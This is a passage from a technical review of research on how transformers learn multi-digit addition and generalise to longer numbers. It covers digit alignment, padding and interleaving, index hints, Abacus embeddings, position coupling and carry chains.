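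Zhao and colleagues explain this order with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Under uniform sampling, the highest digit of an operand gives some information about the highest digit of the sum, because large operands tend to produce large sums. No single operand digit gives any information about the other digits of the sum, unless the carry out of a column is known. In that case, an operand digit in the column gives information about the sum digit there. They propose that a model first learns the highest digit of the sum, which has a direct signal, and in doing so picks up information about carries that makes the next digit down learnable.

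To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of each training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. Accuracy on the lower digits stayed close to chance, even though their training answers were still correct. A model that learned each column separately should still have learned them. Random labels might have disrupted training in general, so in another run they kept the correct answers and gave the model no training signal for the thousands digit. Accuracy on the lower digits again stayed near chance.

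In binary, the random split gives a much stronger direct signal. In an overlapping column with random bits, neither operand digit alone gives any information about the sum digit, because the other is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In a column with a single digit, the sum digit nearly always equals that digit. If binary models also learn from the strongest signals first, a model trained on randomly split sums should learn to copy the top digits of the longer operand well before it learns to add the overlapping columns. If the operands had equal lengths, there would be no digits to copy. This prediction is based on an experiment with four decimal operands, and testing it would require per-digit learning curves for unpadded binary sums.

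### Adding a few long examples

Jelassi and colleagues instead mixed a few long examples into a training set of short ones, a method they call train-set priming. They demonstrated it on multiplication, where their models otherwise failed as soon as the first number had six digits. The training set had 5,000 examples in which a number of up to five digits was multiplied by one of up to three digits. When they replaced 50 of these with examples in which the first number had 35 digits, the model reached close to 100% accuracy on both kinds of problem.

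The method failed with fewer than 25 long examples. The number required grew slowly with the size of the training set, from 30 in a set of 1,000 to 100 in a set of 100,000. Jelassi and colleagues also tried training on short products and then on long ones. This took 1,000 long examples, and the model could no longer multiply the short numbers.

Priming helped only at the lengths that Jelassi and colleagues added. A model primed with 35-digit numbers learned none of the lengths between 5 and 35, and a model primed with even lengths failed on odd ones. When they spread 500 long examples over every length from 6 to 35, accuracy was above 95% at each. Success at a primed length is therefore not strictly length generalisation, and the failure on odd lengths suggests that priming did not teach the model a procedure that works at any length.

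Jelassi and colleagues achieved generalisation beyond the training lengths in addition without priming. In their main comparison, encoders with relative positional encodings, trained on numbers of up to five digits, scored up to 98.3% on 15-digit sums and up to 21.3% on 20-digit sums. Another, medium-sized encoder reached 57% on 20-digit sums. But they drew the test operands uniformly as well, so both operands had the full length in most test sums. These scores are therefore weak evidence about sums in which one operand is much longer than the other.

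Priming might need many more examples for unpadded binary sums, where each example has two lengths. Going from 50 to 150 tokens adds 9,750 new length pairs under the random split, but only 50 new lengths when the operands are equally long. Jelassi and colleagues used about 17 examples for each new length. At that rate, equal-length sums would need about 830 long examples and randomly split sums about 160,000. The larger figure is a worst case, because a model that has learned to add 60 digits to 20 may well manage 61 and 20. The multiplication experiments can't show how far a model would generalise to nearby length pairs in this way, because their second number never had more than three digits.

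In self-improvement, a model answers sums slightly longer than those it has trained on, trains on its own answers and then moves on to longer sums, so the long examples don't need correct answers from a program. The model must be mostly right just beyond its training range, because its mistakes go into the next training set. The sampling rule determines how many new length pairs each round adds. Raising the limit from 24 to 25 digits per operand adds one pair if the operands have equal lengths and 49 if their lengths are drawn independently. An experimenter who wants smaller steps could lengthen one operand at a time.

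## Digit alignment and what padding changes

To add a column, a model must first find the two operand digits that belong to it. This step, called digit alignment, needs no arithmetic. How far back those digits are in the input depends on the lengths of the numbers, the order of their digits and the padding.

### Distances in unpadded sums

An unpadded addition problem has operands of *a* and *b* digits and a sum of *c* digits, all written with the most significant digit first. The columns are numbered from *k* = 0 for the ones. If each symbol is one token, the digit in column *k* is token *a* − *k* in the first operand, token *a* + *b* + 1 − *k* in the second and token *a* + *b* + *c* + 2 − *k* in the sum. Each sum digit therefore comes *c* + 1 tokens after the digit in the same column of the second operand and *b* + *c* + 2 tokens after the one in the first. These distances are the same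 for every digit of the sum because they don't depend on *k*.

In 101 + 10 = 111 (5 + 2 = 7), *b* is 2 and *c* is 3. The ones digit of the sum is the tenth token, and the ones digits of the operands are the sixth and third. The distances are 4 and 7, matching the formulas. A decoder computes each token at the position before it, so its attention has to reach back only 3 and 6 tokens.

The quantity *c* is hard to determine when a model writes the highest digit first. The sum is as long as the longer operand, or one digit longer if a carry leaves the top column, and the model has not yet worked through the carries when it starts. For example, 101 + 10 is 111, but 101 + 11 is 1000, which increases both distances by one. The first digit is easy in binary because every unpadded sum above zero starts with 1. The second digit is harder because it belongs to the twos column in 111 but to the fours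 column in 1000, so the model needs the last carry to know which operand digits to look up.

Writing all three numbers least-significant-first removes *c*. The distances become *b* + 1 and *a* + *b* + 2, and the prompt contains both operands before the answer begins. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, observed that standard transformers still struggle with decimal addition in this order, even when trained on millions of sums with every pair of operand lengths equally common. They suspected that lining up the digits is a bigger obstacle than the addition itself.

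Some experimenters keep the operands in the usual order and reverse only the sum. This makes carries easier to follow, because the model can write each digit as soon as it knows the carry from the previous column. However, the distance from a sum digit to the operand digits in the same column then changes from column to column. For column *k*, counting from 0 at the ones digit, the distance is 2*k* + 2 tokens to the second operand's digit and *b* + 2*k* + 3 to the first's, where *b* is the length of the second operand. For 101 + 10, the ones digit of the sum comes 2 and 5 tokens after the matching operand digits, and the twos digit comes 4 and 7 tokens after its own. Both distances grow by two with each column because the sum digit moves one token to the right and the operand digits move one token to the left.

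### Padding and interleaving

With zero-padding, both operands have *n* digits. Experimenters often pad the sum to *n* + 1 digits, with a leading 0 if there is no final carry, in which case *n* determines all the lengths.

Interleaving alternates the digits of the two padded operands, so 101 and 010 become 100110, made up of the pairs 10, 01 and 10. In the table, interleaved operands are assumed to be written with the most significant digit first and separated from the answer by a single marker.

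| Layout | Back to the second operand's digit | Back to the first operand's digit | Between the two operand digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| unpadded, most-significant-first | *c* + 1 | *b* + *c* + 2 | *b* + 1 |
| unpadded, least-significant-first | *b* + 1 | *a* + *b* + 2 | *a* + 1 |
| unpadded, only the sum reversed | 2*k* + 2 | *b* + 2*k* + 3 | *b* + 1 |
| padded, most-significant-first | *n* + 2 | 2*n* + 3 | *n* + 1 |
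| padded, least-significant-first | *n* + 1 | 2*n* + 2 | *n* + 1 |
| padded, only the sum reversed | 2*k* + 2 | *n* + 2*k* + 3 | *n* + 1 |
| interleaved, sum most-significant-first | *n* + *k* + 2 | *n* + *k* + 3 | 1 |
| interleaved, sum least-significant-first | 3*k* + 2 | 3*k* + 3 | 1 |

Padding makes the distances depend on one length instead of several. A 20-digit number plus a 3-digit number has the same layout after padding as a 20-digit number plus a 15-digit number. But the distances still change with *n*. A model trained on padded, most-significant-first sums of up to 32 digits has had to attend at most 34 tokens back for the second operand and 67 for the first. At 64 digits, it must attend 66 and 131 tokens back. This fits Kuo and colleagues' observation that ordinary transformers struggle to length-generalise on equal-length binary sums without index hints, which are extra tokens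 that label the columns.

Interleaving puts the two operand digits in each column next to each other, whatever the length. An attention head that attends to the previous token can combine them while the model processes the input, so the model then has to locate one position for each sum digit instead of two. The distance from a sum digit to that position still varies by column, and the longest distance grows with *n*.

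### Distances missing from the training data

Huang and colleagues trained on operands of at most 48 digits, so by the formulas the distance was at most 49 to the second operand and 97 to the first. In the longest test bin, both distances were longer than any in training, at least 51 and 101 respectively. The random starting positions in training did not change the distances between digits.

Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, tested whether unfamiliar distances cause errors when no position is new. They kept the input at 256 tokens and trained eight-layer decoders to copy a run of ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. Accuracy was high for delays in that range and fell outside it. Models without positional encoding generalised best to new delays and those with rotary encoding worst. Training on a wider range of delays helped with delays beyond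 it, but the gain grew more slowly than the range. Sampling many operand lengths in training may help with alignment in the same limited way.

Han, Chai and Wang (2026) provide some theoretical support for this in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, which analyses one attention head whose scores depend only on position. They prove that a head with a relative encoding and a single preferred distance keeps working on longer inputs only if the task requires the same distance at nearly all positions. Attending to the previous token meets this condition, but copying the first half of a sequence into the second half doesn't, because the required distance is half the sequence length and so grows as the sequence gets longer.

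Fetching an operand digit in a padded sum resembles copying in this respect, but the theorem doesn't cover addition, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. Real attention heads can also use the content of tokens, and several layers together can do what a single head cannot. The theorem rules out only the simplest method of alignment, a fixed look-back distance.

### Alignment without carries

McLeish and colleagues also tested alignment without carries, using bitwise OR, which gives 1 wherever at least one of two bits is 1. The model receives two binary strings, a longer one of all zeros and a shorter one containing a single 1. It must write a string as long as the longer one, with the 1 in the same place counted from the left. For 001 and 00000, the answer is 00100. Counting from the left corresponds to addition written with the least significant digit first, and the distances between matching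 digits are the same as in unpadded sums written in that order.

They trained on every such problem with strings of up to 20 digits. There are only 3,080 of these problems if either string may be the longer one. Models with a relative position encoding or no position encoding generalised less far than models with an encoding that numbers the digits within each string. The arithmetic in this task is trivial, and most errors were one zero too many or one too few because the models failed to track their position in the strings.

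These errors support the suspicion that alignment is difficult in itself, but they don't measure how difficult it is in ordinary addition. McLeish and colleagues found lower accuracy on bitwise OR than on addition, even though addition requires carries as well as alignment. They suggest that writing the same token many times in a row causes errors. In a long run of zeros, a model also has only position to help it keep its place, whereas the digits of a random sum form local patterns that can help. McLeish and colleagues also trained the OR models for one GPU-hour and the addition models for 24.

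### What padding did for multiplication

In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023), Shen, Bubeck and colleagues measured the effect of padding on decimal multiplication. They trained a GPT-2-style decoder with 124 million parameters on 300,000 products, drawing the length of each factor independently and uniformly from 1 to 5 digits. In the padded format, every factor had five digits and every product had ten. They also tried writing the product with its least significant digit first, with and without padding. The table gives the accuracy on products of two factors of equal length.

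| Format | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic | 67% | 8% | 1% |
| product reversed | 100% | 28% | 2% |
| padded | 86% | 73% | 59% |
| padded and product reversed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At five digits, reversing the product's digits alone had almost no effect, while padding alone raised accuracy from 1% to 59%, and the two together raised it to 100%. Memorisation can't explain this, because the training data contained less than 0.0002% of the possible products of two five-digit numbers. Shen and colleagues explain that without padding, the multiplication sign moves between examples, so the model has to find the sign before applying any rule. With padding, short and long products follow one rule, so what the model learns from easy examples carries over to hard ones.

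These results concern lengths that the model saw in training. Shen and colleagues padded every factor to the largest length in the data, rather than to the longer factor in each example, so each digit always occupied the same place. A rule tied to those places is enough to get these results, and a six-digit factor doesn't fit the format. An experimenter could pad to a width that leaves room for longer test numbers, but those numbers would then put nonzero digits in columns that held only zeros in training, which would also be unfamiliar to the model.

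A regular layout can even hurt accuracy at new lengths. In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues trained models on decimal sums of up to 10 digits in which the model wrote out each column before the answer. Accuracy was 100% at 10 digits and 0% at 11. Given longer operands, the model left out some digits and wrote only ten steps. When they put random spaces between the characters in training, the model could no longer rely on fixed digit positions, and accuracy at 11 digits rose to 99%. At 12 digits, it was only 9%.

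### Finding digits by content

Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, argue that transformers are good at finding a token by its content but bad at finding it by its index, meaning its position in the sequence. Their main test is running parity, where the model states, for each bit, whether the number of 1s up to and including that bit is odd. Each answer depends only on the current bit and the previous answer. In the standard format, all *n* bits come before the answers, so each answer is *n* + 1 tokens after its bit. In the interleaved format, each answer comes directly after its bit.

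They fine-tuned BLOOMZ-560M, a pretrained language model, on sequences of 10 to 20 bits. With interleaving, it generalised perfectly to 60 bits. In the standard format, it did barely better than a model that gave only the final parity. An analysis of which input tokens influenced each answer in a 40-bit sequence showed that the standard format failed right after the twentieth answer, when the model could no longer locate the bit it needed.

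The same idea would remove the need to align digits in binary addition. If each sum digit directly followed its two operand digits, starting from the lowest column, the model would need only the previous five tokens to predict it at any length. These are the operand digits of its own column and the operand and sum digits of the column below, which determine the carry. But this format is close to the easy one that Kaiser and Sutskever avoided, and a model that adds this way has not shown that it can find digits in a normally written sum.

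Ebrahimi and colleagues also kept the standard order and placed a random word before each bit, with the same word before the matching answer. With these markers, the model again generalised perfectly to 60 bits. It failed when the words before the answers didn't match those before the bits, so making every token distinctive was not enough. Marking only every third bit worked almost as well as marking all of them. The markers did not help the same network when it was trained from random weights, so the benefit depended on pretraining. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the network without pretraining had not learned to find a matching word and then move to the token beside it.

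They carried the method over to decimal addition, training on operands of 5 to 10 digits and testing up to 14, in three formats:

- Aligned markers gave all digits of a column the same word. In 12 + 9, the 2, the 9 and the ones digit of the answer shared one.
- Padded aligned markers did the same after the shorter operand had received leading zeros, as in 12 + 09.
- Non-aligned markers gave the two operand digits of a column different words and put both before the sum digit, so the model had to learn which words belonged together.

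Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that aligned markers guide the model to the right digits and that padding simplifies the task further. It makes sense that padding helps even with markers, because without it a column with a blank has only one marked operand digit, while every other column has two. The evidence is weaker than for parity because they used only 32 test sums per length, too few to show small differences between formats.

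### Blocked and interleaved binary sums

Altabaa and colleagues compared four layouts for binary addition, using small decoders trained from scratch. Each operand has *n* random bits, with leading zeros kept, and the answer always has *n* + 1 bits. In the blocked layouts, the first operand comes before the second, and in the interleaved layouts their bits alternate. The operands are always written with the most significant bit first, while the answer is written in either direction. There is no plus sign, but the two operands use different tokens for 0 and 1, so a model can tell them apart even when they are interleaved.

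The length-generalisation test combined three model sizes with nine positional encodings. The smallest models had 2 layers and vectors of 64 numbers, and the largest had 8 layers and vectors of 256. The nine encodings included rotary, sinusoidal and several relative ones, as well as two versions with no encoding. Each of the 27 configurations ran with five random seeds, giving 135 runs per layout. The models trained for 32 passes over 8,192 sums, split evenly between lengths of 8, 16, 20, 24 and 32 bits. The test used 1,024 new sums at each of these lengths and at every multiple of 16 from 48 to 256 bits. The models generated the whole answer themselves, and it counted as correct only if every digit matched.

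A run counted as successful up to a given size if it got at least 90% of sums right at all five training sizes and at every test size up to that one. No run with the blocked, most-significant-first layout was successful up to 256 bits. Altabaa and colleagues grade addition as hard in this layout, and the grade applies only to it. They plot results for the other three layouts as heatmaps in an appendix, but they don't compare the layouts in their discussion of the results, so they draw no conclusion there about how much interleaving or reversing the answer helps.

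The distances suggest what to expect from such a comparison. In the blocked, most-significant-first layout, the two operand bits that match a sum bit are *n* + 2 and 2*n* + 2 tokens back (one less than in the table for the first operand, because there is no plus sign). Going from 32 to 256 bits raises these distances from 34 and 66 to 258 and 514. One relative encoding treats all distances above 16 alike, and another stops distinguishing them at 128. Interleaving makes the operand bits neighbours, so even the first of these encodings could pair them, but the longest look-back at 256 bits is still 514 tokens.

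Reversing the answer lets the model handle carries starting from the least significant bit, but it also puts the answer in the opposite order to the operands, so the distance between an answer bit and its matching operand bits changes with every bit. If reversal made no difference to accuracy, these two effects might be cancelling out. A layout with both the operands and the answer written least significant bit first would separate them, but none of the four layouts does this.

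The failure at 256 bits may also have less to do with length than it seems. In a second experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained and tested a four-layer model with rotary encoding on sums of the same size, from 8 to 256 bits. They used training sets of 256 to 65,536 sums and five seeds. In the blocked, most-significant-first layout, the model learned to add only at small sizes, and success at 8 bits means little because only 65,536 operand pairs exist. At larger sizes, accuracy varied widely between seeds and was still improving with more data. Altabaa and colleagues interpret this as a problem of learning rather than a limit on what the network can represent.

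Every bit has a fixed place in this second experiment, so unfamiliar distances can't explain the failures. Zhong and Andreas's models, which did learn to add at a fixed length, used shorter numbers and wrote the lowest digit first. A model that writes the highest digit first must resolve the carries before it writes any digit that depends on them. The length-generalisation test also used only 8,192 training sums, far fewer than the millions Huang and colleagues used. Some runs may have failed the test because they never mastered 32-bit sums, rather than because of alignment at new lengths.

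### Whether padding makes the test too easy

An obvious objection to padding is that it does part of the task for the model. Whoever adds the leading zeros has already compared the lengths of the operands. If the answer is padded too, the prompt also determines its length. People add 1011 and 110 without writing 110 as 0110, so a model that needs the extra zero has not learned to add numbers as people write them. Success on padded sums is therefore no evidence that a model can add unpadded numbers.

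Padding removes only part of the task. It leaves the carries and the generate, propagate and kill columns unchanged, because a blank already counts as 0. The model no longer has to keep track of two lengths, but it still has to find digits at distances that grow with *n*. A model that adds padded numbers well beyond its training length has therefore solved alignment as well as arithmetic. Interleaving removes more of the task, because it places the two operand digits together in the input.

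Padding also makes failures easier to interpret. When a model fails on unpadded sums, it may have picked the wrong digits or mishandled the carries, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Padded sums of a single size almost rule out the first explanation, so the second experiment of Altabaa and colleagues is informative even though it doesn't test longer inputs. This advantage seems to outweigh the objection when the goal is to find out why models fail, provided researchers report padded and unpadded scores separately.

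Measuring the effect of alignment requires padded and unpadded versions of the same sums. Comparing the results of Altabaa and colleagues with those of Huang and colleagues doesn't isolate this effect, because the two groups also drew their operand lengths differently, which changes the carries as well as the layout. A better experiment would pad the randomly split sums of Huang and colleagues without drawing new digits. For the longest training sums, padding would lengthen the input from 48 operand digits to about 71 on average. If accuracy on longer sums still rose, the layout would have to be the cause, since the arithmetic would be identical.

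## Ways of telling the model which digits belong together

If alignment is the main obstacle, a model should be able to add much longer numbers once its input shows which digits share a column. Researchers tested this in 2023 and 2024, using only decimal numbers. The best models trained on sums of up to 30 digits could add 200-digit numbers. The methods also apply to binary, because the labels and position numbers depend on a digit's position, not its value. This section uses 1101 + 110 = 10011 (13 + 6 = 19) as its example.

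### Index hints

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues introduced index hints in 2023. An index hint is an extra token in front of a digit, and all the digits of a column get the same hint. With the lowest digit first and every number filled up to five columns, the example becomes:

a1b0c1d1e0 + a0b1c1d0e0 = a1b1c0d0e1

The hint *a* marks the ones column, *b* the twos column and so on. Once the model has written *c* in the answer, it can match it to the two earlier copies of *c* and use the digits after them, 1 and 1. It finds the digits by content, as with the markers of Ebrahimi and colleagues, so it doesn't need to calculate how far back they are.

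*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) combined index hints with two changes to the positional encoding. The decoders had 25 million parameters and were trained on 30 million decimal sums of 1 to 40 digits, written with the lowest digit first. The two operands in each sum had the same length, and each was padded with a zero to make room for a final carry. The hints for each sum came from a random stretch of an ordered list of 102, so even the short sums, taken together, trained the model on the whole list. The best of ten runs got over 98% of 100-digit sums right.

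One of the two changes was FIRE, a relative encoding that adds a learned bias to each attention score. For a query at position *i* and a key at position *j*, the bias is

*b*(*i*, *j*) = *f*( log(*c*(*i* − *j*) + 1) / log(*c* · max(*L*, *i*) + 1) ),

where *f* is a small neural network and *c* and *L* are learned numbers. The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so longer inputs don't produce values outside that range. However, the same distance gives different values at different positions. With *c* = 1 and *L* below 100, a distance of 34 tokens gives 0.77 at position 100 and 0.62 at position 300. FIRE therefore doesn't give the model a fixed look-back distance that works at every length.

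The other change was to randomise positions. During training, the tokens of each sum get increasing position numbers, drawn with random gaps from a range longer than any test input. Even short sums then contain both large position numbers and large distances between them. Both are necessary here because a 100-digit sum with hints takes about 600 tokens, compared with about 250 for a 40-digit sum.

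Without the hints, no position encoding worked beyond the training lengths, and models with FIRE or without any position encoding did badly even on 40-digit sums. Zhou and colleagues also found that when models trained on up to 10 digits got 11-digit sums wrong, they had often added digits next to the correct ones. Writing the two operand digits of each column side by side only moved the errors to neighbouring positions in the answer, which makes sense because the model still had to find the right pair.

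### Differences between random seeds

The ten runs behind the 98% result differed only in their random starting weights. All of them added numbers of the training lengths perfectly, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. McLeish and colleagues describe a range from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90 digits.

Zhou and colleagues then trained 15 more models, pairing each of three sets of starting weights with five orders of the training data. The data order also made a large difference, although some starting weights did well with every order. Larger networks were no more reliable. A model with 5 million parameters scored 80% on 100-digit sums, higher than a model with 268 million. Stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small, helped only slightly.

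The errors suggest that the successful runs learned to align digits. Excluding two runs that got almost no answers right, over 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit. A model that misaligned the digits would usually get many of them wrong.

### Abacus embeddings

Index hints double the length of the input and the answer. McLeish and colleagues put the same information into the positional encoding instead. Their Abacus embeddings number the digits within each operand and within the answer, and add a learned vector for each position number to the digit's own vector. The plus and equals signs get position number 0. The table shows the example with the least significant digit first, once with the numbering starting at 1 and once at 37.

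| Token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | + | 0 | 1 | 1 | = | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Start at 37 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 40 | 0 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 0 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 40 | 41 |

Position numbers are counted from the ones digit of each number, so digits in the same column share a position number. The method therefore needs the reversed order, with the ones digit written first. If the highest digit came first, the eights digit of 1101, the fours digit of 110 and the sixteens digit of 10011 would all get the same position number.

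McLeish and colleagues trained 16-layer decoders on 20 million sums with operands of up to 20 digits. They used no padding and made all 400 pairs of operand lengths equally common, with about 50,000 sums per pair. They tested the decoders on 100 sums for each of the 10,000 pairs of lengths up to 100 digits. In 9,600 of these pairs, at least one operand is longer than any in training, and only 80 of those 9,600 have operands of equal length. A high average over all 10,000 pairs therefore requires a model to add numbers of very different lengths.

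Beyond the training range, models with the standard architecture got an average of 92.9% of sums fully right over three runs, while a version that reuses its layers and feeds the input back in averaged 99.1%. In a separate test on operands of equal length, five models each scored at least 95% at 120 digits, six times the training length.

### Position coupling

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, independently developed almost the same method. They also give all the digits of a column the same position number, but they use a different format. The operands keep their usual order, zeros fill up the shorter one, and only the answer is reversed. With 6 as the starting number, the example looks like this:

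| Token | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | + | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | = | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The digits in the ones place are all numbered 9. The answer's digits are written in reverse order, so their numbers are reversed too. The last digit of the answer is numbered 5, which no operand digit shares, because it comes from the final carry.

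A single layer with four attention heads was enough. Cho and colleagues sampled the length of each operand independently and uniformly, and trained each model eight times. They counted a test length as solved if the median run got more than 95% of sums right. The table compares their results with the best runs reported by Zhou and colleagues.

| Longest operands in training | Longest solved with index hints and FIRE, best run | Longest solved with position coupling, median run |
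|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 | 70 |
| 20 digits | 25 | 135 |
| 30 digits | 45 | 200 |
| 40 digits | 100 | 200 |

The figures of 200 digits reflect the longest sums tested. In another experiment, models trained on sums of up to 160 digits did well at 500. However, Cho and colleagues chose the version of each model with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, so they used long sums to select the models, though not to train them.

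They also trained their own models with index hints, on sums of up to 30 digits. Those models worked up to about 50 digits and failed completely from 70. The comparison is somewhat unfair to index hints because the models used an absolute position encoding or none, rather than FIRE. One-layer models with hints could not learn the training sums, probably because the model needs one attention step to connect each hint to its digit and another to find the matching hint, whereas position coupling combines the digit and its column in one vector.

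*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to sums of many numbers. It gives each digit two position numbers, one for its column and one for its operand, and the model writes a running total after each operand. After training on up to 10 operands of up to 10 digits, two-layer models had a median accuracy of at least 90% for every combination up to 30 operands of 30 digits. Models that wrote running totals but used either FIRE or no positional encoding failed completely on 13 operands of 13 digits, so the running totals were not sufficient by themselves.

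### Why the count starts at a random number

Both Abacus embeddings and position coupling learn a separate vector for each position number. If the count always started at 1, sums with operands of up to 20 digits would train only the vectors for 1 to 21, and the 22nd digit of a longer number would get an untrained vector.

During training, McLeish and colleagues therefore start the count at a random number from 1 to *k*, where *k* is usually 100. All the sums in a batch share the same start, and at test time the count starts at 1. Training operands have up to 20 digits and answers have up to 21, so every vector up to *k* + 20 is trained. To test sums of two 120-digit numbers, they set *k* to 101 because the answers can have 121 digits.

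The highest position numbers get the least training. When the operands had up to 40 digits and *k* was 175, the models had trouble with position number 214, which appears only in the longest numbers and only in batches that start at 174 or 175.

Random starts don't help much unless matching digits also share a position number. Cho and colleagues tested random starts with an ordinary absolute encoding, which gives every token its own position number. The models did not generalise well to longer sums, which still contained unfamiliar distances between digits. Longer sums also contain unfamiliar distances with the random offsets of Huang and colleagues. When matching digits share a position number, the distance between them is always zero, and the distance to the next lower column is always one.

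Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) later gave this explanation a theoretical basis in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*. They study a simplified form of attention in which each output depends on a small, fixed number of tokens, and prove that, under some further assumptions, it generalises to longer inputs if those tokens always lie within a limited distance of each other. Position coupling removes the limit on distance, because tokens far apart in the text can have neighbouring position numbers.

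### Attention biases and fixed distances

A model can also align digits without column numbers if the format keeps matching digits a constant distance apart. This is possible because the rule for combining digits is the same in every column. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) builds this symmetry into the attention scores. Before computing the score between positions *i* and *j*, the model adds to the key a learned vector that depends only on *i* − *j*. What the model learns about one column then applies to all of them.

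Their format fills both operands to a fixed width with blank tokens. At a width of six, and with dots for the blanks, the example is

· · 1 1 0 1 + · · · 1 1 0

The network is an encoder that produces all the digits of the answer at once, each at the position of the second operand's digit in the same column. The first operand's matching digit is seven positions to the left in every column, for all operands of up to six digits.

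Sabbaghi and colleagues trained on decimal numbers of up to 5 digits, with the highest digit first, and tested on numbers of up to 50 digits. Accuracy declined gradually but stayed high over most of this range, then dropped sharply at 50 digits. They attribute the drop to the lack of blanks after the plus sign, where every training sum had several. With an absolute encoding, accuracy collapsed at 6 digits.

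Going from 5 to 50 digits is easier with a fixed width, so this result isn't directly comparable with the seemingly smaller gains of other methods. The input is equally long in training and testing, and matching digits are never at a new distance. Han and colleagues proved that a simple relative attention head can keep working under these conditions. Sums wider than the chosen width don't fit the format.

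Sabbaghi and colleagues also tried to teach the symmetry through the training data alone. They kept the absolute encoding and added the same number of zeros to the right of both operands, so that the short sums appeared in every column. The model got over 99.9% of these shifted sums right but still failed on longer numbers. In 10-digit sums, most of its mistakes were in the ones digit. In training, whenever there were digits beyond the fifth column, the ones column had held a zero, so the model had learned a link between the two that doesn't hold in general.

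*Position as Probability* (Lee, 2025) reports that Duan and Shi trained on sums of up to 6 digits and reached 100% accuracy at 50 digits. They did this by setting the attention biases directly to a pattern that suits the task.

### Which methods work without padding

Abacus embeddings have the best evidence of working on unpadded sums, because McLeish and colleagues used no padding in training or testing. The other methods depend on padding to different degrees.

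| Method | Operands in the main experiment | Digit order | Without padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus embeddings | unpadded, all length pairs | all lowest first | works |
| Position coupling | zero-padded | only the answer reversed | works less well in small models |
| Position coupling with running totals | zero-padded | running totals reversed | moderate loss of accuracy |
| Index hints | equal lengths, with a zero for the carry | all lowest first | possible, with less evidence |
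| Relative encoding at a fixed width | filled with blanks | highest first | loses the fixed distance |

Position coupling can number unpadded digits correctly, so padding isn't needed for alignment. Padding still helped the one-layer models of Cho and colleagues, who describe it as apparently crucial for those models. Six-layer models performed better without padding than one-layer models did. Cho and colleagues attribute this to unpadded sums requiring a more complicated procedure, which a larger model can learn more easily. In the experiments with many operands, models without padding were reasonably accurate for numbers of up to about 25 digits.

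*The Imitation Game* points out that the usual form of index hints assumes both operands have the same number of digits. It adapts the hints to numbers of different lengths, including decimal fractions, by counting outwards from the decimal point, so the ones digit always has the same hint. McLeish and colleagues tried index hints with FIRE in their own set-up, training on operands of up to 20 digits. Their models barely generalised, similarly to those of Zhou and colleagues at that training length.

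None of these experiments used unpadded binary sums, so they don't show how well any of the methods would do on Huang and colleagues' task. Abacus embeddings would be the natural first choice, but they would require reversing the digits.

### Whether the designer has solved the problem

The main objection to these methods is that the designer aligns the digits for the model. Lee calls them "hand-crafted supervision". A program has to find where each number begins and which digits belong together in order to assign the position numbers, and the model only has to use the result. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only for tasks with a well-defined structure that the designer can encode.

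The objection applies less to index hints. The model has to write the hints in its answer and find the matching ones in the operands, so it does part of the alignment itself. This extra work may be one reason the method is less reliable than position coupling.

These experiments are, however, very informative about why models fail, and they suggest that the main difficulty is aligning the digits. The position numbers contain no information about carries or digit values, so they would help little if arithmetic were the main difficulty. But with them, even a one-layer model could add numbers several times longer than those in training, while deeper models without shared position numbers failed on the same padded and reversed sums. The bitwise OR experiment supports the same conclusion, because models had trouble with alignment even when there was nothing to carry.

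This evidence shows that alignment was the main obstacle in these tests. But random decimal sums seldom contain long carry chains, so a model with perfect alignment might still fail when a carry has to pass through many columns.

Later work has tried to have the model do more of the alignment itself. Golowich and colleagues train a transformer to predict position numbers as well as tokens, so it can handle tasks in which the right position numbers depend on the input. They report significant length generalisation on such tasks. The designer still has to supply the correct position numbers during training.

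In Lee's design, the model keeps a probability distribution over possible positions for each token, and learns when to move the position forwards, move it back or reset it to zero. Lee trained it on unpadded decimal sums of up to 10 digits, with the lowest digit first and each column written out before the answer. The paper gives two figures for how far it generalised, 20 digits in one place and over 30 in another. Either would be an improvement for a model that has to find the columns itself, but position coupling reached 70 digits after training on sums of the same length. Lee compared the design only with a transformer that used absolute positions, so it is still unknown how it would compare with Abacus embeddings or position coupling on the same sums.

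## Carry chains and why random sums rarely test them

After lining up the digits of a column, a model still needs the carry into that column. The carry may start in the next lower column or as far away as the lowest one, but carries rarely travel far in random sums. A high score on random sums is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle long carry chains.

### The column that decides a carry

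The carry into a column depends on the nearest lower column that doesn't propagate. The carry is 1 if that column generates and 0 if it kills, and any propagate columns in between pass it along unchanged. If every lower column propagates, the carry is 0, because no carry enters the ones column.

Columns below the deciding one have no effect on the carry. In 10110 + 01011 = 100001 (22 + 11 = 33), the twos column generates a carry and the fours and eights columns propagate it, so a carry enters the sixteens column whatever the ones column holds. Changing the first operand to 10111 changes the sum to 100010, which has the same top four digits.

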